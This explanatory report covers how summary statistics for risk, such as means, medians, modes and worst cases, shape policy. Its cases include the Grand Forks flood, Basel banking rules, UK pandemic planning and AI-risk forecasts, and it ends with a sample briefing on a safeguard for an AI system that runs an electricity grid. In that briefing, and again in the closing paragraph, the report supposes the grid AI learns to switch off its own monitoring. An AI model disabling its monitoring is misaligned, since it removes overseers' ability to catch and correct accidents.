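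Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued the opposite in *Probability and Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard Analysis*. They doubted that the weights in a logic tree are probabilities. Experts often use the weights to show how much they prefer one model to another, and may keep a poor model at a low weight because nobody can rule it out. At the very low probabilities that matter for nuclear sites, such a model can control the mean. Abrahamson and Bommer preferred to choose a fractile openly, based on how confident the owner wants to be that the true hazard is no higher.

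Their objection is a good reason to examine the weights but a weaker reason to switch statistics, because a fractile depends on the same weights. If the tenth model's weight in the table rose from 10% to 16%, the 85th percentile for extreme shaking would jump from 0.1 to 10, while the mean would rise from 1.09 to about 1.7. An adviser who doubts an extreme model should openly lower its weight, as they should for an outlying forecaster.

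American regulators have used both the median and the mean. NRC's 1997 guidance on earthquakes used the median, partly because two large studies of sites in the eastern United States had produced medians that were closer together than their means. But the medians were closer because they didn't reflect what the studies disagreed about. NRC's 2007 guidance uses the mean hazard and replaces the old probability threshold with a target for the yearly chance of damage. As at Yucca Mountain, the statistic and the limit changed together, so comparing the two probabilities doesn't show how much stricter the new guidance is.

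### Why bank regulators changed their tail measure

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, changed its statistic more carefully. For years its rules on trading losses relied on value at risk, a quantile. A bank's 99% value at risk is the loss it should exceed only 1% of the time. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Committee concluded that this measure did not capture the size of the losses in the tail. In 2012 it proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall, and it adopted the change in 2016.

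Suppose a bank has a 0.9% chance of losing 1,000 units and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99% value at risk is zero, and would still be zero if the possible loss were a million. If the chance of the loss rises to 1.1%, value at risk jumps to 1,000. A bank can therefore make a dangerous position look safe by keeping the chance of disaster just under 1%. The same increase in probability raises expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes, only from 360 to 440 units, and expected shortfall would also grow with the size of the loss.

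When the Committee replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, it also moved from the 99% level to the worst 2.5% of outcomes, because the two measures then give almost the same figure for losses that follow a bell curve. The 99% value at risk is 2.33 standard deviations, and expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% is 2.34. A bank with such losses would therefore see little difference from the change of statistic itself, while a bank with heavy-tailed losses would need more capital. For a power law with an exponent of 3, the new measure is about 11% higher.

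Capital requirements rose by much more than that. The Committee estimated in 2016 that its new rules would raise capital requirements for trading risks by 22% at the median bank, and by 40% on a weighted average. After it revised the rules in 2019, the estimated average increase was about 22%. Expected shortfall doesn't account for the whole increase, because the reforms also made banks assume they would need longer to sell some assets, limited how far gains in one market could offset losses in another, and rewrote the standard formula for banks that don't use their own models.

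Banks still use value at risk to check their models, by counting the days on which losses exceeded it and comparing their share of all days with the expected 1%. Expected shortfall is harder to check, because a bank may see only a few losses in the tail each year and their average depends heavily on the largest. An AI regulator, with no record of catastrophes, would have to rely almost entirely on the developer's model.

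The Committee's method of calibration is worth copying, even where a different statistic would be better. A regulator that wants to change how AI developers summarise risk could first apply the old and new statistics to the same published set of estimates. For the panel of five forecasters with a mean of 8.5% and a median of 2%, a 3% limit on the median is about as strict as a 13% limit on the mean. Switching to the mean but keeping the limit at 3% would make the rule more than four times as strict. The regulator might have good reasons to tighten the rule, but it should announce that as a separate decision before any developer has submitted an estimate.

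## Learn from headline figures that shaped policy: floods, pandemics, climate and AI

A regulator at least writes down which statistic a legal limit applies to, but figures in briefings and newspapers often lose that label before reaching the people who act on them.

### The 49-foot flood at Grand Forks

On 28 February 1997 the US National Weather Service estimated how high the Red River would rise that spring at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. It expected 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet with average rain and snow. Neither figure had a numerical margin of error, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003). City officials added three feet to the higher estimate and prepared for 52 feet. On 18 April the river broke through the dikes, and four days later it peaked at 54.4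 feet. The National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* of its review puts the damage in and around the two cities at $3.6 billion and attributes no deaths directly to the flood.

The 49-foot figure was roughly a median. *Service Delivery*, another part of the National Weather Service's review, examined twelve spring outlooks for East Grand Forks since 1980. The river had reached or passed the higher figure in six of them.

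Past predictions had also missed by about 10%, or five feet, so someone could have worked out a margin of error from the record. Assuming errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the river would top 52 feet was about 27% if 10% was one standard deviation, or about 11% if 95% of errors were smaller than 10%. Even at 11%, the expected loss was roughly $400 million, which would have justified a lot of extra preparation.

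A forecast of "49 feet, give or take five" would have shown officials that defences built for 52 feet might fail, even though the river peaked slightly above that range, at 54.4 feet.

The political scientist Roger Pielke interviewed local decision makers the following month, and *Oceanography in the 21st Century*, an online textbook, quotes his findings. Some had taken 47.5 to 49 feet as the full range of possible floods. Others had thought 49 feet was the maximum, or had expected exactly 49 feet. Among those who allowed for error, estimates of its size ranged from one to six feet.

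The forecasters had given verbal caveats, but they also repeated the figure of 49 feet in February and March, and again after a blizzard in early April, before they had worked out the effect of the new snow. Many residents found the figure reassuring because it was only 0.2 feet above the record flood of 1979, which Grand Forks had survived.

Officials chose their 52-foot target by adding three feet to the 49-foot forecast, which is unusually good evidence that the missing range affected a decision. Other failures contributed. The forecasters' method for converting the river's flow into a height was unreliable above the 1979 record, and the Army Corps of Engineers had a better one. In the last days the forecast rose in small steps, and crews kept adding "just one more foot" to the levees until it was too late to concentrate on protecting the most important buildings. *Caveant admonitus ("Let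 the forewarned beware")*, a review of the whole warning system, identifies breakdowns at every stage, from collecting data to acting on the warnings.

Ten years after the flood, East Grand Forks's mayor, Lynn Stauss, said residents would have been better prepared if the forecast had been more precise or had stressed its uncertainty (MPR News, *Lessons from the flood*, 2007). His claim is plausible, but as an official he had an obvious interest in blaming the forecast.

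One warning without a number worked well. At a press conference in Washington in March, the weather service told residents to expect "more water than you've ever seen before". Flood insurance sales then rose sharply, according to the National Research Council. People who compared the 49-foot figure with the 1979 flood could conclude that they had seen a flood like this before, but the March warning ruled that out.

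The National Weather Service has since introduced forecasts that give the probability of each river level. Some users had told the agency's assessors that they preferred a single best estimate, and some said that if they got a range, they would use only the top of it.

### "A fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In February 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy it had a "fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who wrote the phrase later said he meant the plan would probably fail, and accounts put the chance he had in mind at 25% or 30%. Kennedy reportedly found the phrase encouraging. At a recent forecasting workshop, trainers asked professionals what "fair chance" means, and the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

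A misreading that large could reverse the decision. If a failed invasion would do as much harm as a successful one would do good, invading is worth attempting with a 60% chance of success but not with a 25% chance.

It is much less clear that the phrase did reverse it. The chiefs were assessing a landing near the town of Trinidad. Kennedy wanted something less conspicuous, so the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, where the chiefs thought it was less likely to succeed. Kennedy also cancelled an air strike shortly before the exiles landed in April. Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

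Writing "a 30% chance" would have made the chiefs' doubts more obvious. But the figure would have been out of date by April because Kennedy had changed the plan it was based on. An estimate of an AI system's risk with a particular safeguard likewise goes out of date if the developer later weakens that safeguard.

### Britain's worst cases, 2009 and 2020

British ministers ask scientists for a "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible scenario, so that hospitals and other services can prepare. In July 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, said that up to 65,000 people in the UK could die. This assumed that 30% of the population would fall ill and that 0.35% of those people would die. If only 0.1% of those who fell ill died, the toll would be about 19,000. If, in addition, only 5% of the population fell ill, it would be about 3,100. Officials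 explained that these were planning figures and not predictions, but the headlines featured the 65,000 figure.

The worst case combined the highest assumptions about how many people would fall ill and how many of them would die. If each number had a 10% chance of being that high, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. The government didn't publish a probability, so readers couldn't tell whether 65,000 deaths was a serious possibility or a remote one.

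By October the government had cut its worst case to 1,000 deaths. In her official review, published in 2010, Deirdre Hine counted 457 deaths and put the cost of the response at about £1.2 billion, but judged it proportionate and effective. In 2011 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was more critical of the worst cases. It found that they had led to sensational reporting, and it wanted the government to tell the public about the most probable scenario.

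The 65,000 figure shaped the news coverage, but it can't have prompted the government's first big vaccine deal. Ministers announced that deal, for up to 90 million doses, in May, two months before the figure came out. Planning for a severe pandemic probably influenced the deal, and buying enough vaccine for the severe case can be sensible even when a mild one is more likely.

In early 2020 the UK's worst-case scenario for COVID-19 assumed that about 80% of people would catch the virus and 1% of those infected would die, which meant more than 500,000 deaths. In March, modellers at Imperial College London published a similar figure, 510,000 deaths in Great Britain, but theirs was an estimate of what would happen if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the virus. Critics later compared this estimate with the actual death toll, which was not a fair test because measures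 had been taken to slow the virus.

A chart shown at a Downing Street briefing on 31 October 2020 is harder to defend. Its highest curve reached about 4,000 deaths a day in December. That scenario was weeks old and implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the time of the briefing, when the true figure was under 300. The government also had to correct another slide, lowering the top of a projected range from 1,500 deaths a day to 1,000. The Office for Statistics Regulation warned that publishing figures without explaining where they came from could confuse people and undermine their confidence.

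The prime minister announced a second lockdown in England at the same briefing, but there is little evidence that the chart caused the decision. Ministers had settled on the lockdown beforehand, hospital admissions were rising, and government scientists had proposed a short lockdown in September. The chart did help to justify the decision in public.

A worst case can also make planners too passive. The UK's COVID-19 inquiry found in 2024 that before the pandemic the government had relied too heavily on one scenario, a severe influenza outbreak. The government had planned to cope with the deaths in that scenario and had paid too little attention to preventing them.

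### A sea-level range that left out ice flow

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that by the 2090s sea level would be 18 to 59 centimetres higher than in the late twentieth century, across six emissions scenarios. The range left out rapid changes in how ice sheets flow into the sea, because scientists didn't understand them well enough to model them.

The panel said this clearly. It added that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if ice flow increased in step with temperature, that larger rises were possible, and that it could not give an upper limit. But "18 to 59 centimetres" is easier to repeat than the explanation, and it looks like a complete range. The panel's 2001 report had given 9 to 88 centimetres. The two reports treated uncertainty differently, but some readers concluded from the figures that the danger had shrunk.

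Planners in richer countries soon considered sea-level rises above the 59-centimetre figure. In 2008 a Dutch government committee recommended preparing for a rise of 65 to 130 centimetres by 2100, including the effect of sinking land. In 2009 the UK's official climate projections added a high-end scenario of 93 centimetres to 1.9 metres for testing plans, not as a forecast. The planners of London's flood defences considered increases of up to 2.7 metres in extreme water levels. Their plan set out a series of improvements and the observations that should trigger each one, so London could delay the most expensive work without ruling it out.

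These planners evidently noticed the omission, so the 2007 range didn't mislead them for long. Smaller authorities without their own scientists may have relied on the 59-centimetre figure, but tracing a particular sea wall to it is difficult. The case that the summary did harm is therefore weaker than at Grand Forks.

The panel's 2021 report separated the two kinds of uncertainty. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. It also said that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, because scientists still understand some ice-sheet processes poorly. Extending the likely range to two metres would have suggested much better evidence for that figure than there was.

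### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in *The New York Times* that half of the AI researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, from future AI. They used the figure to argue that world leaders should respond to AI before it was too late. Harris and Raskin had also used it in talks about AI's dangers.

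The figure restates the median answer, 10%, to one question in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. The essay mentioned more than 700 respondents, but fewer than 200 of them answered this question. The question was about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. Another version, about future AI advances in general, had a median answer of 5%.

The larger 2023 survey repeated both versions and added one with a deadline.

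| Cause of extinction or severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row should not be the highest. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than the outcome in the first row. Different researchers answered each version, but chance differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap, since the same gap had appeared in 2022. It is more likely that naming a way for the disaster to happen made it easier to imagine.

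Suppose a safeguard costs 70 units and would prevent the 1,000-unit loss. It breaks even at a risk of 7%. A minister who heard "half of researchers say at least 10%" would buy it, and one who heard "the median is 5%" would not, although both statements describe the same survey. A minister who used any of the three means would buy it.

Nobody has shown that the statistic changed a law. Harris attended a private meeting on AI with US senators in September 2023, but so did the heads of several AI companies, and the senators heard many other arguments. The statistic is also old. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has a more recent median, from 2026, of 5% by 2100, but that figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity and excludes disempowerment, so comparing the two doesn't show whether researchers have become more or less worried.

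### The year in "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own development and becomes far more capable than people. *AI 2027* called the story its authors' "best guess", which could refer to a mean, a median or a mode. The year in the title was a mode, the most likely value.

When the team began writing, 2027 was also the median estimate of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, but by publication his median had moved to 2028. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had later medians, so Alexander suggested reading AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

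The most likely date (the mode) can be far from the median when some of the possible dates are very late. Suppose a forecaster gives AI of this kind a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 48% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that it arrives by the end of that year is 25%. The median is 2029, because the chance of arrival by the end of a given year first passes 50% then.

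Suppose that a safeguard will be ready at the end of 2027, and that if the AI arrives earlier there is a 10% chance of the 1,000-unit loss. The risk of that loss is 2.5%, so spending 30 units to have the safeguard ready sooner is not worthwhile. A minister who mistook 2027 for the median arrival year would put the risk at 5% or more and approve the spending.

The authors revised their forecasts several times. The table shows their median dates for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row subtracts the shift of about 18 months that they announced in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

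| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In January 2026 several newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" the timeline for AI doom, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described the change similarly. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved, but less than many readers would have thought. The AI Futures Project complained that articles in *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and elsewhere had compared the old mode with newer medians or model results. Some had also attributed to Kokotajlo a date from the project's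 website that used Lifland's assumptions.

In a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the most likely year had moved even less, to around 2028 or 2029.

An article reposted from the magazine *Inc.*, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), also got the event wrong, saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent in late 2027, and in one of the two endings it kills nearly everyone in 2030.

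The authors are partly responsible. They admit that they hadn't reported their old medians or new modes very prominently. Lifland told AXRP that the title had drawn more attention to the date than they expected, though a title with a single year in it was likely to do that.

Medians can mislead even a careful reader. In the same interview, Lifland gave a median of 2032 for AI that automates coding and 2035 for AI that matches top experts. Lifland's median for the gap between them was about 15 months, not the three years you get by subtracting the dates, because medians of skewed quantities can't be added or subtracted in this way.

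Lifland and Kokotajlo's score for their own scenario, AI 2027, also depended on how they averaged. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reported that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, based on an average over categories of prediction. The average over individual predictions was 75%, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained why they preferred the 65% figure, and by July new data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

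The forecasts then moved sharply. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become slightly earlier and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

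The main reason was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, largely because of AI. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at less than 4%. The August forecast was much less resilient than the phrase "somewhat more confident" implied.

METR's estimate was uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, gives the speed-up as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions. It also reports that AI's share of the acceleration, about 80%, was a guess. But the one-line summary attached to the article says that the forecast moved forward by five months, which is how far the AI-driven speed-up is ahead of the 2025 scenario. Kokotajlo's forecast moved by more than that, from a 50% chance before 2029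 to a likely arrival in 2027.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the US vice president, JD Vance, read the 2025 scenario, and according to TechCentral.ie he seemed to refer to it when discussing competition with China. The scenario therefore reached a senior official, but this evidence doesn't show whether Vance took 2027 for a median or whether the date influenced any policy.

### Different errors need different corrections

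The table compares what readers lost in each case with the evidence that the loss affected a decision.

| Case | What readers lost | Likely effect | Evidence of an effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Forks | The range | Too little preparation | Strong, though other failures contributed |
| Bay of Pigs | The probability behind a phrase | Too much confidence | Weak, because the plan changed |
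| UK pandemics | The difference between a worst case and a forecast | Alarm, then distrust | Strong for news coverage, weak for decisions |
| Sea level | A warning about missing ice flow | Too little preparation | Indirect |
| AI Impacts survey | The wording of the question | Depends on the version | No decision traced to it |
| "AI 2027" | The difference between a mode and a median | An early date seems too likely, and revisions seem too large | Read by the vice president, with no known effect |

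Restoring the range would have helped at Grand Forks, but it would not have fixed the sea-level figure, which already had one. Suppose an adviser estimates a 2% risk, with a range of 0.5% to 8%, that an accident with an AI system causes the 1,000-unit loss. The estimate leaves out theft of the system. If theft adds 1.5 percentage points, the total risk is 3.5% and the 30-unit safeguard is worth buying, even though the 2% was right for accidents. An adviser who can't estimate the risk from theft should say next to the 2% that it covers only accidents, and that the total would reach the 3% threshold if theft added just one percentage point.

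A worst case should be labelled as one. If the minister hears only "up to 8%", the safeguard looks clearly worth buying, and if nothing goes wrong the adviser may seem to have exaggerated. The adviser should give the 2% first and say how likely the 8% is to be right. If nobody knows how likely it is, the 8% can still be used to test whether a plan would cope, as London's planners used their 2.7 metres, but it shouldn't go into the break-even calculation as the estimate.

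## Assemble and check the report

An adviser can put a label beside every figure on the page, but can't control what a newspaper does with those figures. Most of the material for the page comes from the panel that answered 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 30%. Suppose the loss comes from an accident with a new AI system that helps to run a country's electricity grid, and that the accident would cost 1,000 units on average instead of exactly 1,000.

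### A one-page report

> The minister must decide by March whether to spend 30 units on a safeguard that would prevent a serious accident with the grid's new AI system. Our estimates cover accidents before the end of 2030, assume that nobody buys the safeguard, and exclude deliberate attacks. We advise buying it. We put the chance of an accident at 8.5%, the simple average of five forecasts. An accident would cost 1,000 units on average, so the expected loss is 85 units, and the safeguard is worth its price at any chance above 3%. The forecasts are 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 30%, with a median of 2%, so three of the five forecasters would not buy the safeguard. The 30% forecast, whose author expects the system to learn to switch off its own monitoring, supplies 70% of the average. We think four accidents in five would cost about 250 units and the fifth about 4,000, the largest loss we counted,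 so the chance of losing 4,000 units is 1.7%. A six-month test of the monitoring would have a 75% chance of lowering our estimate to 4% and a 25% chance of raising it to 22%. Both figures are above 3%, so we see no reason to wait. We will revise the estimate when the test ends or when the developer installs a more capable version. Our advice would change if the safeguard stopped fewer than about 35% of accidents, if an accident cost less than about 350 units on average, or if you gave the 10% and 30% forecasts a combined weight of less than about 11%.

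The decision comes first because the minister can't judge any of the numbers without knowing the event, the deadline and whether the forecasters assumed a safeguard. The mean comes next because the break-even calculation uses it and a busy reader may remember only one number. The median and the five forecasts follow immediately so that nobody mistakes the 8.5% mean for a consensus.

The report should include the loss paragraph because an adviser can reverse the advice by changing only the assumed losses. If the worst fifth of accidents each caused a loss of 10,000 units, the average loss would be 2,200 and the break-even probability would fall to about 1.4%. Even a minister who trusted only the 2% median would then buy the safeguard. If losses were capped at 1,000 units, the average loss would be 400 and the break-even probability would be 7.5%, so the mean would be only just above it.

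Advisers are most likely to get the paragraph on movement wrong, because they tend to expect too much from the next study. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions whose answers would narrow this gap, but settling one of the best by 2030 would close only about 5% of it, or one percentage point. An adviser who promises the minister that a test will cut the estimate from 8.5% to 4% should be able to name the forecasters who have agreed to revise their estimates based on the result.

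The conditions that would change the advice come last because they refer to everything above them. They also give opponents of the purchase something specific to dispute.

### If there is room for only two sentences

The commonest short version is a median with nothing around it:

> Experts put the risk of a serious accident with the grid's AI system at 2%. Opinions differ.

A minister who knows about the 3% threshold would decline the safeguard, saving 30 units but accepting an expected loss of 85 by the full report's estimate. A minister who doesn't know about the threshold could decide either way, since 2% can sound small or alarming. The second sentence doesn't help either minister because it would be equally true if the forecasts ran from 1.9% to 2.1%.

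The same space is enough for the advice, its main reason and its main weakness:

> We advise buying the 30-unit safeguard. It is worth its cost if the chance of an accident by 2030 is above 3%, and five forecasts of that chance average 8.5%. The median forecast is only 2%, so this advice depends on giving weight to the two highest forecasts, 10% and 30%.

This minister would probably buy the safeguard or ask what the two forecasters know, and either response is reasonable. A report that gave only the 8.5% would lead to the same purchase, but the minister might later learn from a critic that most of the panel gave estimates below the threshold, and trust the next briefing less.

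The shorter version leaves out the tail because the 1,000-unit average already includes it. It also leaves out the monitoring test because neither result would change the purchase. But if the test could bring the estimate down to 1%, the second sentence should mention it, since the minister might prefer to wait for the result.

### The template applied to Wave 9

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecasts a 10% chance that a catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly. This is one of the best-known recent estimates. The table compares the template with the Forecasting Research Institute's summary post announcing the forecast.

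| Part of the report | In the summary post | Missing from the post |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and event | Event, dates and scenario | A decision, which the adviser must supply |
| Mean and pooling rule | Nothing | The mean |
| Median and spread | The median expert's answer | Percentiles and number of respondents |
| Tail of losses | A minimum of a tenth of humanity | How much of the 10% is extinction |
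| Expected movement | Forecasts for slow and rapid progress | The chance of rapid progress |
| What would change the advice | A summary of the experts' reasons | Forecasts with and without new laws |

The post refers readers to the panel's website for question details and an analysis of the reasons. An adviser should look there for the percentiles before briefing anyone. The institute's full reports can be much more detailed than its posts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, gives quartiles and deciles and breaks down its 277 experts into 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. The make-up of the group matters because, in the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 12%, above the 3% threshold, while the median superforecaster put it at about 2%,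 below the threshold.

Even without the percentiles, the median gives a minimum for the mean. If the median is 10%, at least half of the experts answered 10% or more, and none can have answered below zero, so the mean is at least 5%. If a minister was sure of rapid progress and this catastrophe was the 1,000-unit loss, the expected loss would be at least 50 units, and the minister could buy the 30-unit safeguard without seeing another figure.

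When the experts assumed no scenario, their median estimate was 5%, which guarantees only that the mean was at least 2.5%. One more percentile could show that the mean was above 3%. A lower quartile above 2% would be enough, because a quarter of the answers would then add at least half a percentage point to the 2.5%. An upper quartile above 7% would also be enough. The mean is probably well above 2.5%, because answers to such surveys are usually lopsided, but an adviser shouldn't have to guess, since the institute has the answers and can calculate it.

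The missing probability of rapid progress is harder to fill in. *Introducing LEAP*, the 2025 announcement of the panel's first results, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance of a slow one. A reader objected that the experts had instead estimated which scenario the world would most closely resemble, and the institute corrected its wording. The difference matters because the world could be closer to the rapid scenario than to the others and still fall well short of it.

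With that caution, an adviser can still use the 23% as the probability of the rapid scenario in a rough check. If the risk is 10% in that scenario and at least 2% in every other, the overall risk is at least 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or 3.8%. The check is rough because it combines forecasts from two surveys and treats the medians as if one person held them all. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel again when it expected rapid progress, and an adviser should use those newer answers.

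The 10% probably partly reflects the expected effect of laws that don't exist yet, which makes it too low for a minister deciding whether to pass one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

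The experts may not have counted the same events. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Experts who gave higher shares argued that AI was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. A war that AI helped to start might therefore be counted only by the first group.

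An adviser would have to look elsewhere for the size of the loss. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government have insurers price severe AI scenarios. Insurers might produce a believable figure for a failed power grid, but they have little evidence on which to base one for the deaths of 800 million people. The adviser may have to leave that figure blank, and the report should show the blank instead of omitting the line.

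The summary post's heading can also mislead. It describes a "roughly 5x increase" in risk from slow to rapid progress, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk increases more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. Both 2030 figures are below 3%, so they would lead the minister to the same decision.

### A reviewer's checks

Someone who didn't write the report should read it before the minister does. The table lists five questions for that reader to ask and, for each one, the sign in the text of a bad answer.

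| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Did the adviser choose the statistic before seeing the results? | "We used the median because a few high answers distorted the mean" |
| Would another defensible summary change the advice? | A single figure with no list of forecasts |
| What does the range mean? | "The risk is between 0.1% and 30%" |
| Does one forecaster or model drive the mean? | A mean far above the median, and no account of the highest forecast |
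| What would trigger an update? | "We will keep this estimate under review" |

The sentence about distorted means might be honest, but a reader can't tell whether the adviser would have written it if the high answers had supported the advice. The adviser can remove that doubt by naming the statistic in a dated note before the forecasts arrive. Giving a reason that doesn't depend on the results also helps. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports medians for some expert forecasts and means for others, and explains that it uses means where the probabilities of several outcomes must add up to 100%. Medians often don't add up to 100%. If three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two, all three medians are 25%, for a total of only 75%.

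A reviewer should also check whether each figure the report borrows for comparison is a mean or a median. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives mean probabilities from its 272 experts, while the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's headline figures are medians. Some of the gap between the two surveys may therefore come from this difference, as well as from their different definitions of a catastrophe.

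A reviewer needs the individual forecasts to check whether summarizing them differently would change the advice. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, publishes them. For a natural pandemic with around a million deaths over a decade, the group lists its six forecasts (30%, 25%, 24%, 28%, 10% and 21.6%), their range, the pooling rule (a geometric mean) and the result, 22%. The plain mean is 23.1% and the median is 24.5%, so the choice of rule hardly matters here. The entry also shows a historical rate that implies 33.5%, which is higher than all six forecasts, and a reviewer would want to know why the forecasters went below it.

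The report should state what each range describes, as in "our five forecasters answered between 0.1% and 30%". Readers are most likely to misunderstand an unlabeled range when the spread of experts' answers appears next to a range from a computer model.

The reviewer can remove each forecast in turn to see whether one forecaster drives the mean. Without the 30% forecast, the grid panel's mean falls to 3.15%, which still favours the safeguard, but a little more doubt about the forecasts would reverse that conclusion. Forecasts by AI models need a further check because they may not be independent of one another. The Forecasting Research Institute sensibly allows only one model from each family in its automated forecasts, but at the launch in September 2026 two of the four models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so their errors may still be related.

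A promise to review the estimate doesn't commit anyone to updating it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends observable triggers, such as AI systems independently completing software projects of several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. It also advises planners to prepare for plausible scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. That is good advice for contingency plans, but a minister deciding whether to pay for a measure still has to judge whether the risk is above or below 3%.

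Another option is to update on a fixed schedule. The dashboard described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reruns its forecasts every week. It also estimates how they would change if AI advanced faster than expected. When each model assumed that AI would reach, by March 2027, a level of ability that the model had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded, the forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. A minister with a 3% threshold could ignore a change of that size, and would soon stop reading a weekly briefing that reported it.

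To make a trigger useful, the report should therefore state which decision it would reopen. If the grid's AI system turns out to be able to switch off its monitoring, the estimate without the safeguard rises to 22%, but the minister will already have bought the safeguard. The minister might then have to decide whether to take the system off the grid until the developer has fixed it.
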